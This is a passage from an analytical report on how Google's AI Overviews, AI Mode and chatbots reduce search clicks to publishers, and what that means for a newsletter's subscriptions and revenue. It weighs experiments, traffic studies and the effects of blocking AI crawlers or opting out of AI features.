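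The researchers revised the paper in June. PPC Land reports that the new version covers 68,089 searches, 41% of them with an Overview, and that showing Overviews reduces clicks per search from 0.62 to 0.37, a fall of 39.8%. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* gives the correct fall near the top but later wrongly describes outside clicks as increasing when Overviews appear. The percentages are also easy to mix up, because showing an Overview cuts clicks by 38%, while hiding it raises them by about 61% from the smaller starting number.

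After two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. About 60% of participants had kept the extension, Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. People who began to see Overviews clicked less and those who stopped seeing them clicked more, which makes it less likely that a hidden difference between the groups caused the original result.

### Which searches lose clicks

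More than 80% of the Overviews appeared at the top of the page, and nearly all of the loss came from those. With an Overview at the top, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the Overview was lower down, they made 0.68 with it showing and 0.69 with it hidden. Moving an Overview down the page wouldn't necessarily save the clicks, because Google decides where each one goes and may put them lower on searches where people were going to click anyway.

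The highest-ranked pages lost the most clicks. When an AI Overview appeared at the top of the page, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23, a fall of almost half. A newsletter that ranks first for a common question therefore stands to lose more clicks than one that ranks sixth, which had few to begin with.

The June revision also splits searches by purpose. Searches for information made up 71% of the total, and 53% of them triggered an Overview. Only 15% of searches for a particular site triggered one, as did 6% of searches by people who wanted to buy or do something. Agarwal and Sen found no measurable loss in the last two groups, although they had fewer of those searches to study. People who search for a newsletter by name will therefore usually still see ordinary links, at least outside AI Mode.

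### Click quality and satisfaction

Google's claim about quality clicks suggests that the missing visits had little value. Reid has said that Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page and leaves almost at once. If so, the extra clicks in the group with Overviews hidden should include a higher share of bounces than the rest. The June revision tested this. In both groups, about four in ten same-tab clicks led back to the results page, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. Time on the site didn't differ measurably either.

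Suppose 40% of the clicks that people still make when they see an Overview lead back to the search results. If all the clicks that the Overview removed would also have led back, the rate would be about 64% in the group whose Overviews were hidden. Agarwal and Sen found no difference close to that size between the groups.

Google might still be measuring something else. Sen told Seufert that the researchers couldn't see whether people went on to buy anything, and that Google has far more data. Google's claim may also be about people who click a link inside an AI answer, and the experiment had too few of those clicks to judge. In Agarwal and Sen's summary of the revised paper, links in Overviews supplied about 8% of clicks. The researchers counted clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the results page, so the 38% fall already accounts for visits that came from Overviews.

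Some sites may get more from these links. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of the AI features to see how many clicks it would lose. The 21% estimate covers AI Mode as well as Overviews and comes from a single site.

Participants didn't seem to miss the Overviews. Both groups rated their overall satisfaction with Google and the quality of its information at about 4 out of 5, and they found information equally easy to find. But the survey came at the end of the two weeks, and Agarwal told Seufert that people might have forgotten small conveniences by then. The result therefore suggests that people can do without Overviews, but it is weaker evidence that Overviews are useless to them.

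Google's claim that AI makes people search more is harder to reject. People with Overviews made 98 searches on average, compared with 93 for those without. The difference could be due to chance, but a real increase is also possible, since the estimate ranges from about 12 fewer searches per person to 22 more. Even so, people with Overviews made fewer clicks to outside sites over the two weeks, about 51 each compared with 60, so any extra searches didn't make up for the clicks lost per search.

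### AI Mode and the limits of the experiment

The third group made 0.36 outside clicks per search in AI Mode, compared with 0.52 across all searches for people on ordinary Google and 0.64 for those without Overviews. The real gap may be wider, because the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, even if it contained several questions.

Agarwal and Sen call this part of the study exploratory, because many people dropped out or installed another extension to avoid AI Mode. Those who stayed may have been unusually happy to get answers without clicking. Even they rated their overall satisfaction more than a point lower than the other groups did. If Google moved everyone to AI Mode, publishers would probably lose more clicks than they do to Overviews, but we can't tell from the experiment how many more.

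The main result is also limited to American desktop users who do online studies for money. People may behave differently on phones, where an Overview can fill the whole screen. The study had fewer participants than the roughly 1,500 in its registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. It counted clicks to all outside sites, including shops and encyclopaedias, so it doesn't give a separate figure for publishers or newsletters.

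It also misses some of the ways AI reduces visits. For example, questions that people now ask ChatGPT instead of Google don't appear in either group. Sen thinks the effect of Overviews could shrink if people learn to scroll past them, or grow if Google makes search more like AI Mode.

### Wikipedia in English, German and French

Overviews reached everyone in the United States in May 2024 and many other countries later, which allows a much larger comparison. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with those to the same articles in German, and makes a similar comparison with French. After the American launch, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. The average of the two is equivalent to about 100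 million fewer visits a month.

The comparison assumes that search visits in the different languages would have moved in step without AI Overviews. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false launch date of March 2024, they found no significant effect, which supports the assumption. The fall in English also remains statistically significant under moderate departures from it, where the languages drifted apart after the launch by up to 35 or 40% of the largest change seen before it, but it might not if they drifted further.

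An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, had a much larger headline figure of about 15%. It compared all page views, including those that didn't come from search, and used Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese as the other languages. It also compared the number of views lost rather than the percentage. Daily views of the average English article fell by 17%, from 1,458 to 1,216. Views fell by more in Hindi (38%) and Indonesian (27%), but these counted as small losses because the articles had far fewer views to start with.

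In percentage terms, English did better than two of the four languages it was supposed to have fallen behind. The newer estimate is more reliable because it counts only visits from search and compares percentages. The latest version also includes a comparison with Japanese, which shows a fall of 16.53%. The researchers treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because it covers a shorter period and the two readerships are less alike.

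A 5% fall at Wikipedia is compatible with a 38% fall in the experiment. The Wikipedia figure averages over readers of English Wikipedia everywhere, including countries that didn't yet have Overviews, and over searches that didn't trigger one. If Americans made 40% of the search visits to English Wikipedia, for instance, and accounted for the whole fall, their visits would have fallen by about 13%. Overviews were also probably less common in 2024 than in early 2026.

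Wikipedia lost visits even though it is one of the sources that AI Overviews cite most often. So for the average article, the links in AI Overviews didn't make up for the readers who stayed on Google.

### Pew's browsing records from 2025

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found a similar gap in clicks before anyone had run an experiment. It analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, whose 68,879 searches produced an Overview 18% of the time. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. When there was an Overview, they clicked a source inside it on only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, against 16% of visits to pages without one.

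Google dismissed the findings, which Pew first published in July 2025, as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The comparison does have a weakness, because Google chooses which searches get an Overview, and people might click less on those searches even without one. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits, and the gap remained, but they don't claim to have shown that Overviews caused it. They also had to reload the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the original searches, so some of the pages may have changed.

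The experiment suggests that the first problem was smaller than it looked. When Agarwal and Sen hid the Overviews, people clicked almost as often on searches that would have triggered one as on other searches (0.61 clicks per search against 0.66). Simply comparing pages with and without Overviews would therefore have come close to the true effect in their data. By Pew's rates, people clicked 47% less often when an Overview appeared, not far from the experiment's 38%.

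### The loss across all searches

A 38% loss on 42% of searches comes to about 16% of all clicks from Google to outside sites. Across all searches in the experiment, people with Overviews made 0.52 outside clicks per search, 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by people without them. Counting each person's clicks over the two weeks gives a difference of about 15%. The true loss for these users is therefore probably between 15 and 20%.

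The total loss of clicks depends as much on how often Overviews appear as on how much they reduce clicks when they do. Pew recorded them on 18% of searches in March 2025. At that rate, the same 38% loss on those searches would remove only 7% of all clicks. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found AI answers on 55 to 70% of searches in most countries that had them, which would imply a total loss of 21 to 27%. But the study used questions chosen by its researchers, so that share is probably too high for everyday searching.

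Broader search data fit the 16% estimate fairly well. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports that the share of US Google searches ending without a click rose from 60.45% in 2024 to 68.01% in early 2026. The share that led to a click therefore fell by about 19%, although the article gives a fall of 22.9%. These data don't confirm the estimate, because they include clicks on ads and on Google's own services and reflect every cause of change, not only AI answers. But an effect several times larger would be hard to reconcile with them.

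The share of publishers' losses that Overviews explain depends on the starting date. According to Chartbeat, search referrals in November 2025 were 21% below their level in May 2023, before Overviews existed. A 16% loss from Overviews would account for about three-quarters of that drop. Referrals fell by 33% between November 2024, an election month, and November 2025, but Overviews were already common at the start of that period. If they spread from 18% to 42% of searches over that year, they would have cut clicks by about a further 10%, less than a third of the fall.

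The most recent losses are even harder to attribute to AI Overviews. Google referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026. Even if Overviews had gone from appearing in no searches to appearing in 42% of them during that year, the average site would have lost only 16%. Google's AI Mode, chatbots that people use instead of Google, and ranking changes could all have contributed to the rest. The experiment measures only the effect of Overviews, so the total loss from AI, including AI Mode and chatbots, could be larger.

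### Why some publishers lost more

Publishers differ in how many of the searches that lead to them trigger an AI Overview. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* looked at the 100 search terms that brought each site the most traffic in May 2025. Overviews appeared for 40 of them at People magazine, 32 at the Daily Mail and 21 at the Washington Post. The loss of clicks also depends on where a page ranks. PPC Land cites two studies by Ahrefs, a search-software company, which estimated that an Overview cut clicks to top-ranking pages by 34.5% in early 2025 and 58% in early 2026. The experiment found a fall of almost half for the first result, which is between those two estimates, although the Ahrefs studies didn't assign Overviews at random.

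Some of the most alarming numbers are for visits from all sources, not just search. Michigan Public's story reports that traffic to CNN's website fell by about 30% in a year, and that Business Insider and HuffPost lost around 40%. A site that gets half its visits from search would lose only 19% of its traffic even if every search showed an Overview and this reduced its clicks from search by 38%. Falls of 30 or 40% must therefore have other causes as well, unless a site depends on search for nearly all its readers.

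Publishers with the largest losses have the most reason to talk about them. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next in which the median publisher's Google referrals were 10% lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Twice as many members reported losses as gains, so a fair number gained visits from Google.

### What the estimates mean for the example newsletter

Half of the example newsletter's visits come from search, and the table applies the experiment's results to those visits. It assumes that lost visitors would have signed up and paid at the usual rates.

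| Kind of search that brings readers | Fall in search visits | Steady number of payers | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average mix of searches | 16% | 920 | $73,600 |
| Only searches for information | 20% | 900 | $72,000 |
| Only searches phrased as questions | 25% | 875 | $70,000 |
| Only searches that show an Overview | 38% | 810 | $64,800 |

The third row uses 64.7%, the rate at which Xu and colleagues found Overviews on searches phrased as questions. This gives a 25% loss, less than half the 58% that DMG's figures implied for such a newsletter. The experiment is the better guide because it compared the same kinds of search with and without an Overview.

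## Whether the lost visits would have become subscribers

These dollar figures assume that the people who stop clicking would have signed up as often as other visitors from Google. Many publishers doubt this. Someone who searches "How much juice is in a lemon?", an example from Digiday's *One year in*, wants a number and probably would never have subscribed to a cooking newsletter. Piano's *The great traffic reckoning* lists weather, horoscopes and service articles among the pages that have lost the most visits.

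The opposing view is that search mattered even though few search visitors ever subscribed. In the example newsletter, one search visitor in 1,000 eventually pays, but half of the new paying subscribers come from search.

### Sign-up and payment rates by source

Visitors from chatbots usually sign up more often than visitors from search, although the gap varies widely. Owens found in July 2025 that 9% of the newsletter's visitors from ChatGPT and 4% of those from Perplexity joined the free list, compared with 2.5% from Google. Owens gave no visitor counts. If ChatGPT had sent 100 people and nine had signed up, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 16%.

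Microsoft Clarity measured one month of conversions on 1,277 publisher and news domains for a study published in November 2025. Visitors from chatbots signed up 11 times as often as visitors from search and subscribed about 2.4 times as often. But Microsoft labels both figures as click-through rates, and its software detected sign-ups and subscriptions automatically, so a "subscription" may be only a click on a subscribe button. Search visitors also appear to have subscribed more than three times as often as they signed up, which would be odd if signing up was free and subscribing cost money.

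Piano's figures are closer to actual payments. For 2025, Silberman reports revenue per user of $15.50 for visitors from AI tools, $5.45 for direct visitors and $3.36 for search visitors. These amounts are probably per thousand people, because *Piano Media Benchmarks* (Belyus, 2025) defines the same measure that way.

| Who measured | Sites | Outcome | Visitors from AI | Visitors from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
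| Owens | One newsletter | Free sign-up | 9% (ChatGPT), 4% (Perplexity) | 2.5% |
| Microsoft Clarity | 1,277 publisher and news domains | Sign-up | 1.66% | 0.15% |
| Microsoft Clarity | The same domains | Subscription, possibly unpaid | 1.34% | 0.55% |
| Silberman | Hundreds of publisher sites | Subscription revenue, probably per 1,000 visitors | $15.50 | $3.36 |

The newspaper Le Monde has reported an even larger gap. Its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, said that visitors from ChatGPT become subscribers at 26 times the rate of visitors from Facebook and 260 times the rate of visitors from Google's Discover feed. Search Engine Journal notes that Dreyfus gave no actual rates, visitor numbers or dates. Neither comparison involves search, and people scrolling through a feed haven't asked for anything, so visitors from almost any other source would compare well with them. The figures also imply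 that Discover visitors subscribe at a tenth of the rate of Facebook visitors. That matters because Discover has been replacing some of the visits that publishers lost from search.

Not everyone finds that AI visitors are better. Digiday reported that BrightEdge, a search-software company, had tracked "near-zero" direct conversions from AI search. Such conversions can include newsletter sign-ups. Langer, who writes a newsletter about AI in the media, cites Chartbeat's finding that news sites get the most page views from AI platforms but the least engagement per article. Langer also warns that most conversion figures come from companies that sell AI-visibility services or own the chatbots. Microsoft's study, for instance, found that visitors from its own chatbot, Copilot, subscribed at a higher rate than visitors from any other chatbot.

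Kaiser and Schulze (2026), in *Frontiers*, provide a larger and more careful comparison, using a year of data from 973 online shops, including more than 50,000 purchases by people who arrived from ChatGPT. Earlier industry reports had put the conversion rate of chatbot visitors anywhere from nearly nine times that of organic search to 9% below that of non-AI channels. Among visitors to the same shop, Kaiser and Schulze found that those from ordinary search were 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in several of their checks. Shoppers aren't newsletter readers, and ChatGPT's conversion rate was still rising when the data ended in August 2025, but the results show that chatbot visitors aren't always much more likely to buy.

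Comparing visitors to the same site matters because chatbots and search engines send people to different kinds of publication. Silberman found that the AI conversions were concentrated at a handful of companies, mostly publishers that serve businesses. If chatbots send more of their visitors to specialist sites with expensive subscriptions, those visitors will look valuable in the pooled figures even if they behave like other visitors to the same sites.

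### Why a high sign-up rate doesn't mean more subscribers

People who click through from a chatbot have already read its answer and still want more, while those who only needed a fact don't click. This raises the sign-up rate among the visitors who do arrive, even if reading the answer made no one more likely to subscribe.

The sign-up rate among visitors from a chatbot isn't enough to tell a writer whether the newsletter has lost sign-ups. Suppose 1,000 people would have visited the example newsletter from Google, and 25 of them would have joined the free list, but they all ask a chatbot instead. If 100 of them click through and nine sign up, the sign-up rate is 9% and the newsletter has lost 16 sign-ups. If 278 click through, including all 25 who would have signed up anyway, the rate is again 9% but the newsletter has lost none.

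Chatbots may also bring in readers that Google wouldn't have. One of Owens's readers suggested that chatbots interpret people's requests better than search engines do, and so send them to more suitable pages. Kaiser and Schulze found that ChatGPT did relatively better in complex product categories, which fits that idea. Microsoft Clarity's *AI Visitors Show Stronger Intent Signals Than Traditional Channels* reports that visitors from AI platforms open fewer pages but engage more deeply. Either better matching or selection could produce that pattern.

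The people who still click on Google's results when an AI Overview appears are probably a selected group too. Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no measurable difference in how quickly visitors left or how long they stayed. But if only one search visitor in 1,000 ever pays, a newsletter could lose many of its future paying subscribers without the average visit visibly changing.

### What Piano's records show about the missing visitors

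Piano's 2025 records are the best available evidence on whether the missing search visitors would have paid. Across hundreds of sites, search traffic fell by 36%, while new subscription revenue per search visitor rose by 31%. Silberman also reports that revenue fell by 16% but doesn't specify which kind. It is probably new subscription revenue from search, because a 36% drop in visitors combined with a 31% rise in revenue per visitor gives a 16% drop in revenue.

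If so, the missing visitors made up 36% of search traffic but only 16% of the revenue from it. On average, each was worth about 44% as much as the average search visitor had been. That supports the view that AI answers mostly remove poor prospects, but not the stronger claim that the missing visitors were worthless.

Price rises could make the missing visitors look less valuable than they were. If publishers were charging new subscribers 10% more by the end of the year, the number of new subscribers from search must have fallen by about 24%. The missing visitors would then have been about two-thirds as likely to subscribe as the average search visitor. Piano's data also can't show how much of the fall in traffic was due to AI.

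Silberman divides search visitors by how often they came and reaches a more reassuring conclusion. One-off visitors, who viewed a single page in a month, fell from 18% of the total audience to 12% and brought in 0.3% of new subscription revenue. The most engaged group, with at least five page views and four active days a month, fell only slightly, from 3.3% to 3%.

However, these are shares of a shrinking audience. If the 9% fall in total audience covers the same months, the number of highly engaged search visitors fell by about 17%, and the middle group, with two to four page views a month, fell by about 32%. Silberman reports that publishers lost nearly as much revenue from highly engaged search visitors as from the middle group, a group three times the size. Publishers therefore lost some of their best prospects as well as people who wanted a quick fact.

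One-off visitors also bring in very little revenue partly because of how they are defined. A reader who decides to subscribe usually opens more than one page to do it, and so doesn't count as a one-off visitor. Neither does a reader who comes back a week later.

Earlier data from Piano show little about how a decline in search traffic affects publishers' revenue, because the visits its clients lost came mostly from social media. Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2024, these clients' visitor numbers grew by 5% and their revenue by 28%. About three-quarters of the sites that lost visitors still appear to have increased their revenue. Belyus also reports that visits from Google rose by 9%, while those from Facebook fell by 34% and those from X by 49%. Social media had never brought in many subscribers, and Google was still a top source of them. The publishers also increased revenue by raising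 prices and improving renewals.

### First visits and later payments

Sales records tend to undervalue the channels that introduce readers to a publication, because analytics software usually credits a sale to the last link the buyer clicked. Kaiser and Schulze caution that this industry-standard method understates channels that mainly help people discover something.

The problem is especially serious for newsletters because so many readers pay after an email. Suppose a reader finds the example newsletter's tax post through Google in March, joins the free list, and pays in September after clicking a link in an email. The software may record the payment under email, with no connection to search. If AI answers had stopped her from finding the post, the newsletter would have lost her subscription.

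Readers who reach a site in several ways are also far more likely to subscribe. Marshall, in *Publisher insights from Piano’s subscription benchmark report*, gives conversion rates of 0.04% for people who arrived through one channel, 1.21% for three channels and 2.37% for four or five. Scire reports that Piano also found the number of channels predicted subscribing better than the performance of any single channel. Keen readers tend to use more channels anyway, so removing search wouldn't reduce subscriptions by anything like these ratios. But search is often how a reader first arrives, and someone who never makes that first visit can't come back through email or a bookmark.

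At some publications, search visitors are good prospects for subscriptions. Piano describes a large American public media organisation whose search visitors became paying subscribers at a higher rate than its direct visitors. In Microsoft Clarity's data, the subscription rate was also higher for search visits (0.55%) than for direct visits (0.41%). Search does better in this comparison because it brings in new people, while many direct visitors already subscribe and can't do so again.

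The share of free sign-ups who go on to pay also varies by source. Company figures cited in Doyal's *What Substack Doesn't Tell You About Your Subscribers* imply that sign-ups from Substack's recommendations become paying subscribers at about a third of the rate of other sign-ups. Search sign-ups could convert at a higher or lower rate than average, and Owens's figures cover sign-ups to the free list but not later payment. MediaPost gives a rate of about 3% for registered users as a whole, close to the example's 4%, but that 3% figure dates from 2022.

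### No experiment has measured paid subscriptions

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to see AI answers and then measured how many paid for a subscription. Agarwal and Sen ran the closest experiment on Google, but they designed it to measure clicks, time and browsing.

The study would also have been too small to measure payments. Its two main groups clicked through to outside sites roughly 43,000 times. If one in 20 of those clicks had gone to a site that sold subscriptions, and those visitors had paid as often as the example newsletter's visitors, the study would have produced about two new paying subscribers, probably after its two weeks were over.

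*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at the Washington Post, which sells subscriptions. It included 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's own search box over 38 days in October and November 2024. All of them got ordinary results, and 10,922 also got an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five articles. Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search, but they searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles each.

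This suggests that an AI answer can encourage reading when every link leads back to the same publisher. Lee and colleagues point out that on Google, the extra searches may benefit only Google. They leave the effect on subscription renewals to future research.

### What the example newsletter would lose

If AI Overviews remove 16% of the example newsletter's search visits, it loses 3,200 visits, 80 free sign-ups, and about three new paying subscribers a month.

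The 16% estimate assumes that Overviews appear on 42% of searches. If they appeared on 80% and each had the same effect, the newsletter would lose about 30% of its search visits. The table also includes a scenario in which it loses all of them.

| | Overviews on 42% of searches | Overviews on 80% of searches | No search visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search visits lost per month | 3,200 | 6,080 | 20,000 |
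| Sign-ups lost per month | 80 | 152 | 500 |
| Payers after one year | 969 | 941 | 806 |
| Steady number of payers | 920 | 848 | 500 |
| Steady yearly revenue | $73,600 | $67,800 | $40,000 |

### How long the loss takes to appear

With 4% monthly churn, about 39% of the eventual fall in payers appears in the first year, and it takes 17 months for half of it to appear. In the 16% case, a newsletter that counts revenue month by month would earn only about $1,400 less in that first year than it would have otherwise.

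The writer might not notice anything wrong. New paying subscribers would fall from 40 a month to about 37, but chance alone would move the count by about six in a typical month. The writer would need more than a year of records to distinguish the fall from chance. The drop in free sign-ups, from 1,000 a month to 920, could be visible within a month or two if nothing else changed.

Readers who take a long time to pay add to the delay. In the Piano report that Marshall summarises, 20% of subscribers had paid within a month of registering, and most of the others took between two and 12 months. If everyone in the example waited six months before paying, the newsletter would have lost 17 payers after a year instead of 31.

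The delay also depends on how readers pay. In Belyus's benchmarks, 24% of monthly subscribers remained after 13 months, compared with 68% of annual subscribers. The example newsletter, with a constant 4% monthly churn, would keep 59% over the same period. On average, about 10% of monthly subscribers leave each month, so a publication that relied on them would reach half of its eventual loss in about six months. A publication with only annual subscribers would take almost two years.

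Steady revenue is more reassuring in businesses that don't depend on renewals. The Information describes many companies that don't sell ads on their websites and have lost traffic without losing revenue so far. One is Tafer, a Mexican hotel chain whose web traffic fell by 25% while its revenue grew. A hotel has to keep filling its rooms, so a shortage of new customers should show up in its revenue fairly soon.

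### Replacing search readers with chatbot readers

At Owens's 9% rate, the newsletter would need about 890 visits from ChatGPT to replace the 80 lost sign-ups. It would need 2,000 visits at Perplexity's 4% rate and about 4,800 at Microsoft Clarity's 1.66%. If chatbot readers joined the free list at 9% but then paid at only a third of the usual rate, as with Substack's recommendations, it would need about 2,700 visits to replace the lost paying subscribers.

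It is unlikely to get that many. AI tools supplied at most 0.1% of the audience on Piano's sites in 2025, which would be 40 of the example's 40,000 monthly visits. In Kaiser and Schulze's data, ChatGPT sent about one visitor for every 200 from Google's ordinary results, or 100 a month for the example. At a 9% sign-up rate, those 100 would bring nine sign-ups. Even if chatbots supplied 1% of all visits, slightly above Chartbeat's figure for publishers' page views, those 400 visits would bring 36 sign-ups, less than half the number lost.

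The real numbers are probably higher, because many chatbot visits lose their source labels. Estimates cited by Langer range from about a third of these visits to over 90%. But the newsletter's total already includes any sign-ups from them, so labelling the visits correctly wouldn't add subscribers.

### The assumptions that matter most

The size of the fall in search visits has the largest effect on the dollar loss. The eventual loss ranges from $6,400 a year if search visits fall by 16% to $40,000 a year if they stop entirely. For any given partial fall, the loss depends most on how likely the missing visitors were to subscribe. The table keeps the fall at 16% and changes one other assumption at a time.

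| Assumption changed | Revenue before the fall | Yearly revenue lost | Share of revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | $6,400 | 8% |
| Missing visitors would never have signed up | $80,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Missing visitors were worth 44% of the average search visitor | $80,000 | $2,800 | 3.6% |
| Search supplies 24% of visits instead of half | $80,000 | $3,100 | 3.8% |
| 1% of free sign-ups pay instead of 4% | $20,000 | $1,600 | 8% |
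| Monthly churn is 5.47% instead of 4% | $58,500 | $4,700 | 8% |

The share of revenue lost stays at 8% when the paid conversion rate or churn rate changes. It does depend on the share of visits that come from search, which a writer can look up. It also depends on how many of the people who didn't visit would have subscribed, and there is no data on that to look up.

Piano's 44% is the best available estimate for the missing visitors, but it comes mostly from larger publishers and may not apply to every newsletter. Agarwal and Sen found some evidence that Overviews reduced clicks more among older people and those comfortable with AI tools. Many of a technology newsletter's most likely subscribers might be comfortable with AI tools. If the missing visitors were more likely than average to subscribe, the loss would be more than $6,400.

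The discount for poor prospects should also shrink as search traffic falls further. If the example newsletter lost 60% of its search visits, as small publishers did over two years, the 44% estimate would put the eventual loss at about $10,700 a year instead of $24,000. The $10,700 figure is probably too low, because once the casual visitors have gone, further losses must come from people who were more likely to subscribe. If search sent nobody, the newsletter would lose all 500 of its monthly search sign-ups, including everyone who would later have paid.

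## Whether blocking crawlers or locking posts helps

Newsletter publishers can't make Google send them more visitors, but they can decide how much of their writing is open to AI companies and non-subscribers. They can leave free posts open to everyone, block only AI crawlers, require readers to register, or, most strictly, put every post behind a paywall.

Blocking crawlers through robots.txt takes little effort and readers don't notice it, but some crawlers ignore the file. Locking posts on the publisher's own server stops those crawlers too, but the publisher loses some people who would have subscribed after reading a free post.

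### Why one publisher's refusal changes little

Suppose ten websites, including the example newsletter, explain the tax rule from the earlier example well enough for an answer engine to use. If the newsletter withholds its post, the engine answers from the other nine. People still get their answer without visiting the newsletter, and the newsletter loses its link beside the answer.

The answer disappears only if every site withholds its text. If each of the ten sites had a 50% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would is about one in 1,000. At 90% each, it is about 35%. For a tax rule, the chance is close to zero because the tax office publishes the rule and wants people to read it.

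Answers could get worse well before that point. An engine that loses the best explanations has to rely on older or less detailed pages, and more people might then click through to a site they trust. So publishers could gain by withholding their work together, but each has a reason to let the others do it, because if nine of ten sites withdraw, the tenth gets all the citations. Publishers can't easily agree to withdraw together, since competition law often forbids rivals to organise a joint boycott.

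A publisher is in a stronger position if no other page can replace what it offers, such as a private database of shipping prices.

### Newspapers that blocked AI crawlers

The best evidence on blocking comes from large news sites. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) followed 30 of them, ranging from Fox Sports, with about 190 million visits in 2023, to CNN, with 6.75 billion. About three-quarters blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, and most blocking began in the second half of 2023. The share was below 60% among the 500 largest news sites and below 10% among top retailers.

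Because the sites started blocking at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare each blocker with sites that hadn't blocked yet or never did:

**effect of blocking = change in visits at sites that blocked − change over the same weeks at sites that hadn't**

The study measured each change from the week before the site blocked crawlers. A news story that raises traffic to every site by a tenth cancels out when the two groups are compared. The method assumes that, without the blocking, traffic to both groups would have changed by the same proportion.

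Within six weeks, weekly visits to the sites that blocked crawlers had fallen by about 7% relative to the other sites. Zhao and Berman repeated the comparison with three sources of traffic data.

| Data | What it measures | Estimated change | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | Estimated visits worldwide | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | Estimated visits, with an attempt to exclude bots | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
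| Comscore | Desktop browsing by American households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore figures matter most because Comscore's panel contains only people. Blocking bots could lower a count that includes bots even if the site lost no readers. Comscore's estimate is similar to the others, but its range includes no fall at all, and a second statistical method shrinks the fall to under 2%. The evidence that blocking drove people away is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowered measured traffic.

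Zhao and Berman checked other explanations for the fall in traffic after sites blocked AI crawlers. Before blocking, these sites' traffic had moved in line with traffic at the other sites, and a recent fall in visits didn't predict which sites would block. Of the 24 sites that blocked AI crawlers, 19 changed nothing else in robots.txt and the other five made only minor changes. They also gave sites false blocking dates at random. In two of the three versions of this test, none of the 50 random draws produced a fall as large as the real one.

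Zhao and Berman offer two explanations for the loss. Chatbots may mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of going to its site directly. The publisher also loses clicks on links in chatbots' answers. They favour the first, since chatbots sent very few visitors before May 2024.

Neither explanation fits the speed of the fall well. Blocking a training crawler in 2023 kept new articles out of future models, but existing models still contained information about CNN. Six weeks also seems too short for fading brand awareness to have caused the fall. The comparison group may partly explain the result. Only six of the 30 sites never blocked, so as more sites started blocking, the comparison came to depend on a handful of publishers. If those few happened to do well that autumn, blocking would look more harmful than it was.

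The effect also becomes hard to distinguish from zero after about 20 weeks, although the estimates stay negative. It varies by publisher size. The 50 largest publishers lost about 7%, those ranked 51 to 100 lost about 3%, and those ranked 101 to 500 gained about 2%, but the last two figures could easily be due to chance. In their introduction, Zhao and Berman describe the effect on smaller publishers as "similarly negative", but their estimates for the smallest groups are slightly positive.

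Even those groups probably contain few sites as small as a one-person newsletter. The study also stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, because the researchers wanted to exclude their effect. Chatbots link to sources far more often now, so sites that block their search crawlers could lose more clicks than they did then.

If the example newsletter lost 7% of its visits permanently, it would eventually lose $5,600 a year. If the visits came back after six weeks, the loss would be about $650 in total.

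Publishers also changed their pages after ChatGPT's release. News sites' use of interactive elements such as buttons and forms grew by 68% relative to retailers' sites, and their use of advertising technology grew by 50%. Zhao and Berman see this partly as a move towards material that a language model can't easily copy, and suggest that distinctive formats may be a steadier response than blocking. The evidence for that is thin. Sites that added more images of one kind had somewhat better traffic trends, but a correlation across 30 sites can't show that the images kept readers. The growth in advertising technology may mean only that publishers were trying to earn more from each remaining visit.

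### What Google lets publishers refuse

Blocking chatbots' crawlers does not affect AI Overviews, which rely on Googlebot. Until 2026, a publisher could keep its text out of Overviews only by giving up something in ordinary search results, such as its place in them or the description under its link.

In June 2026, Google began testing a separate switch in Search Console. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes how the switch fits with the older controls.

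| Control | What the publisher refuses | Cost in Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Search generative AI switch | Use of its text and links in AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover | Visits from those features |
| Google-Extended, a name in robots.txt | Training of future Gemini models, and use in the Gemini app and Google's Vertex AI service | None in ordinary results |
| Noindex, an instruction to search engines | Any appearance in Google Search | All visits from Google |

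The switch covers a whole site, not single pages. It is set to "include" by default, and a change takes effect in a day or two. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. PPC Land describes a rollout to only a subset of site owners so far. Google developed the switch with Britain's regulator, but Herdl's *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK* says owners in the US and other countries have also reported seeing it.

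Opting out removes the newsletter from the Overview, but the Overview usually stays on the page. Google warns in its documentation that content from other sites may look similar to the excluded site's. This is the same collective problem as before, and the example newsletter's numbers show how much it matters.

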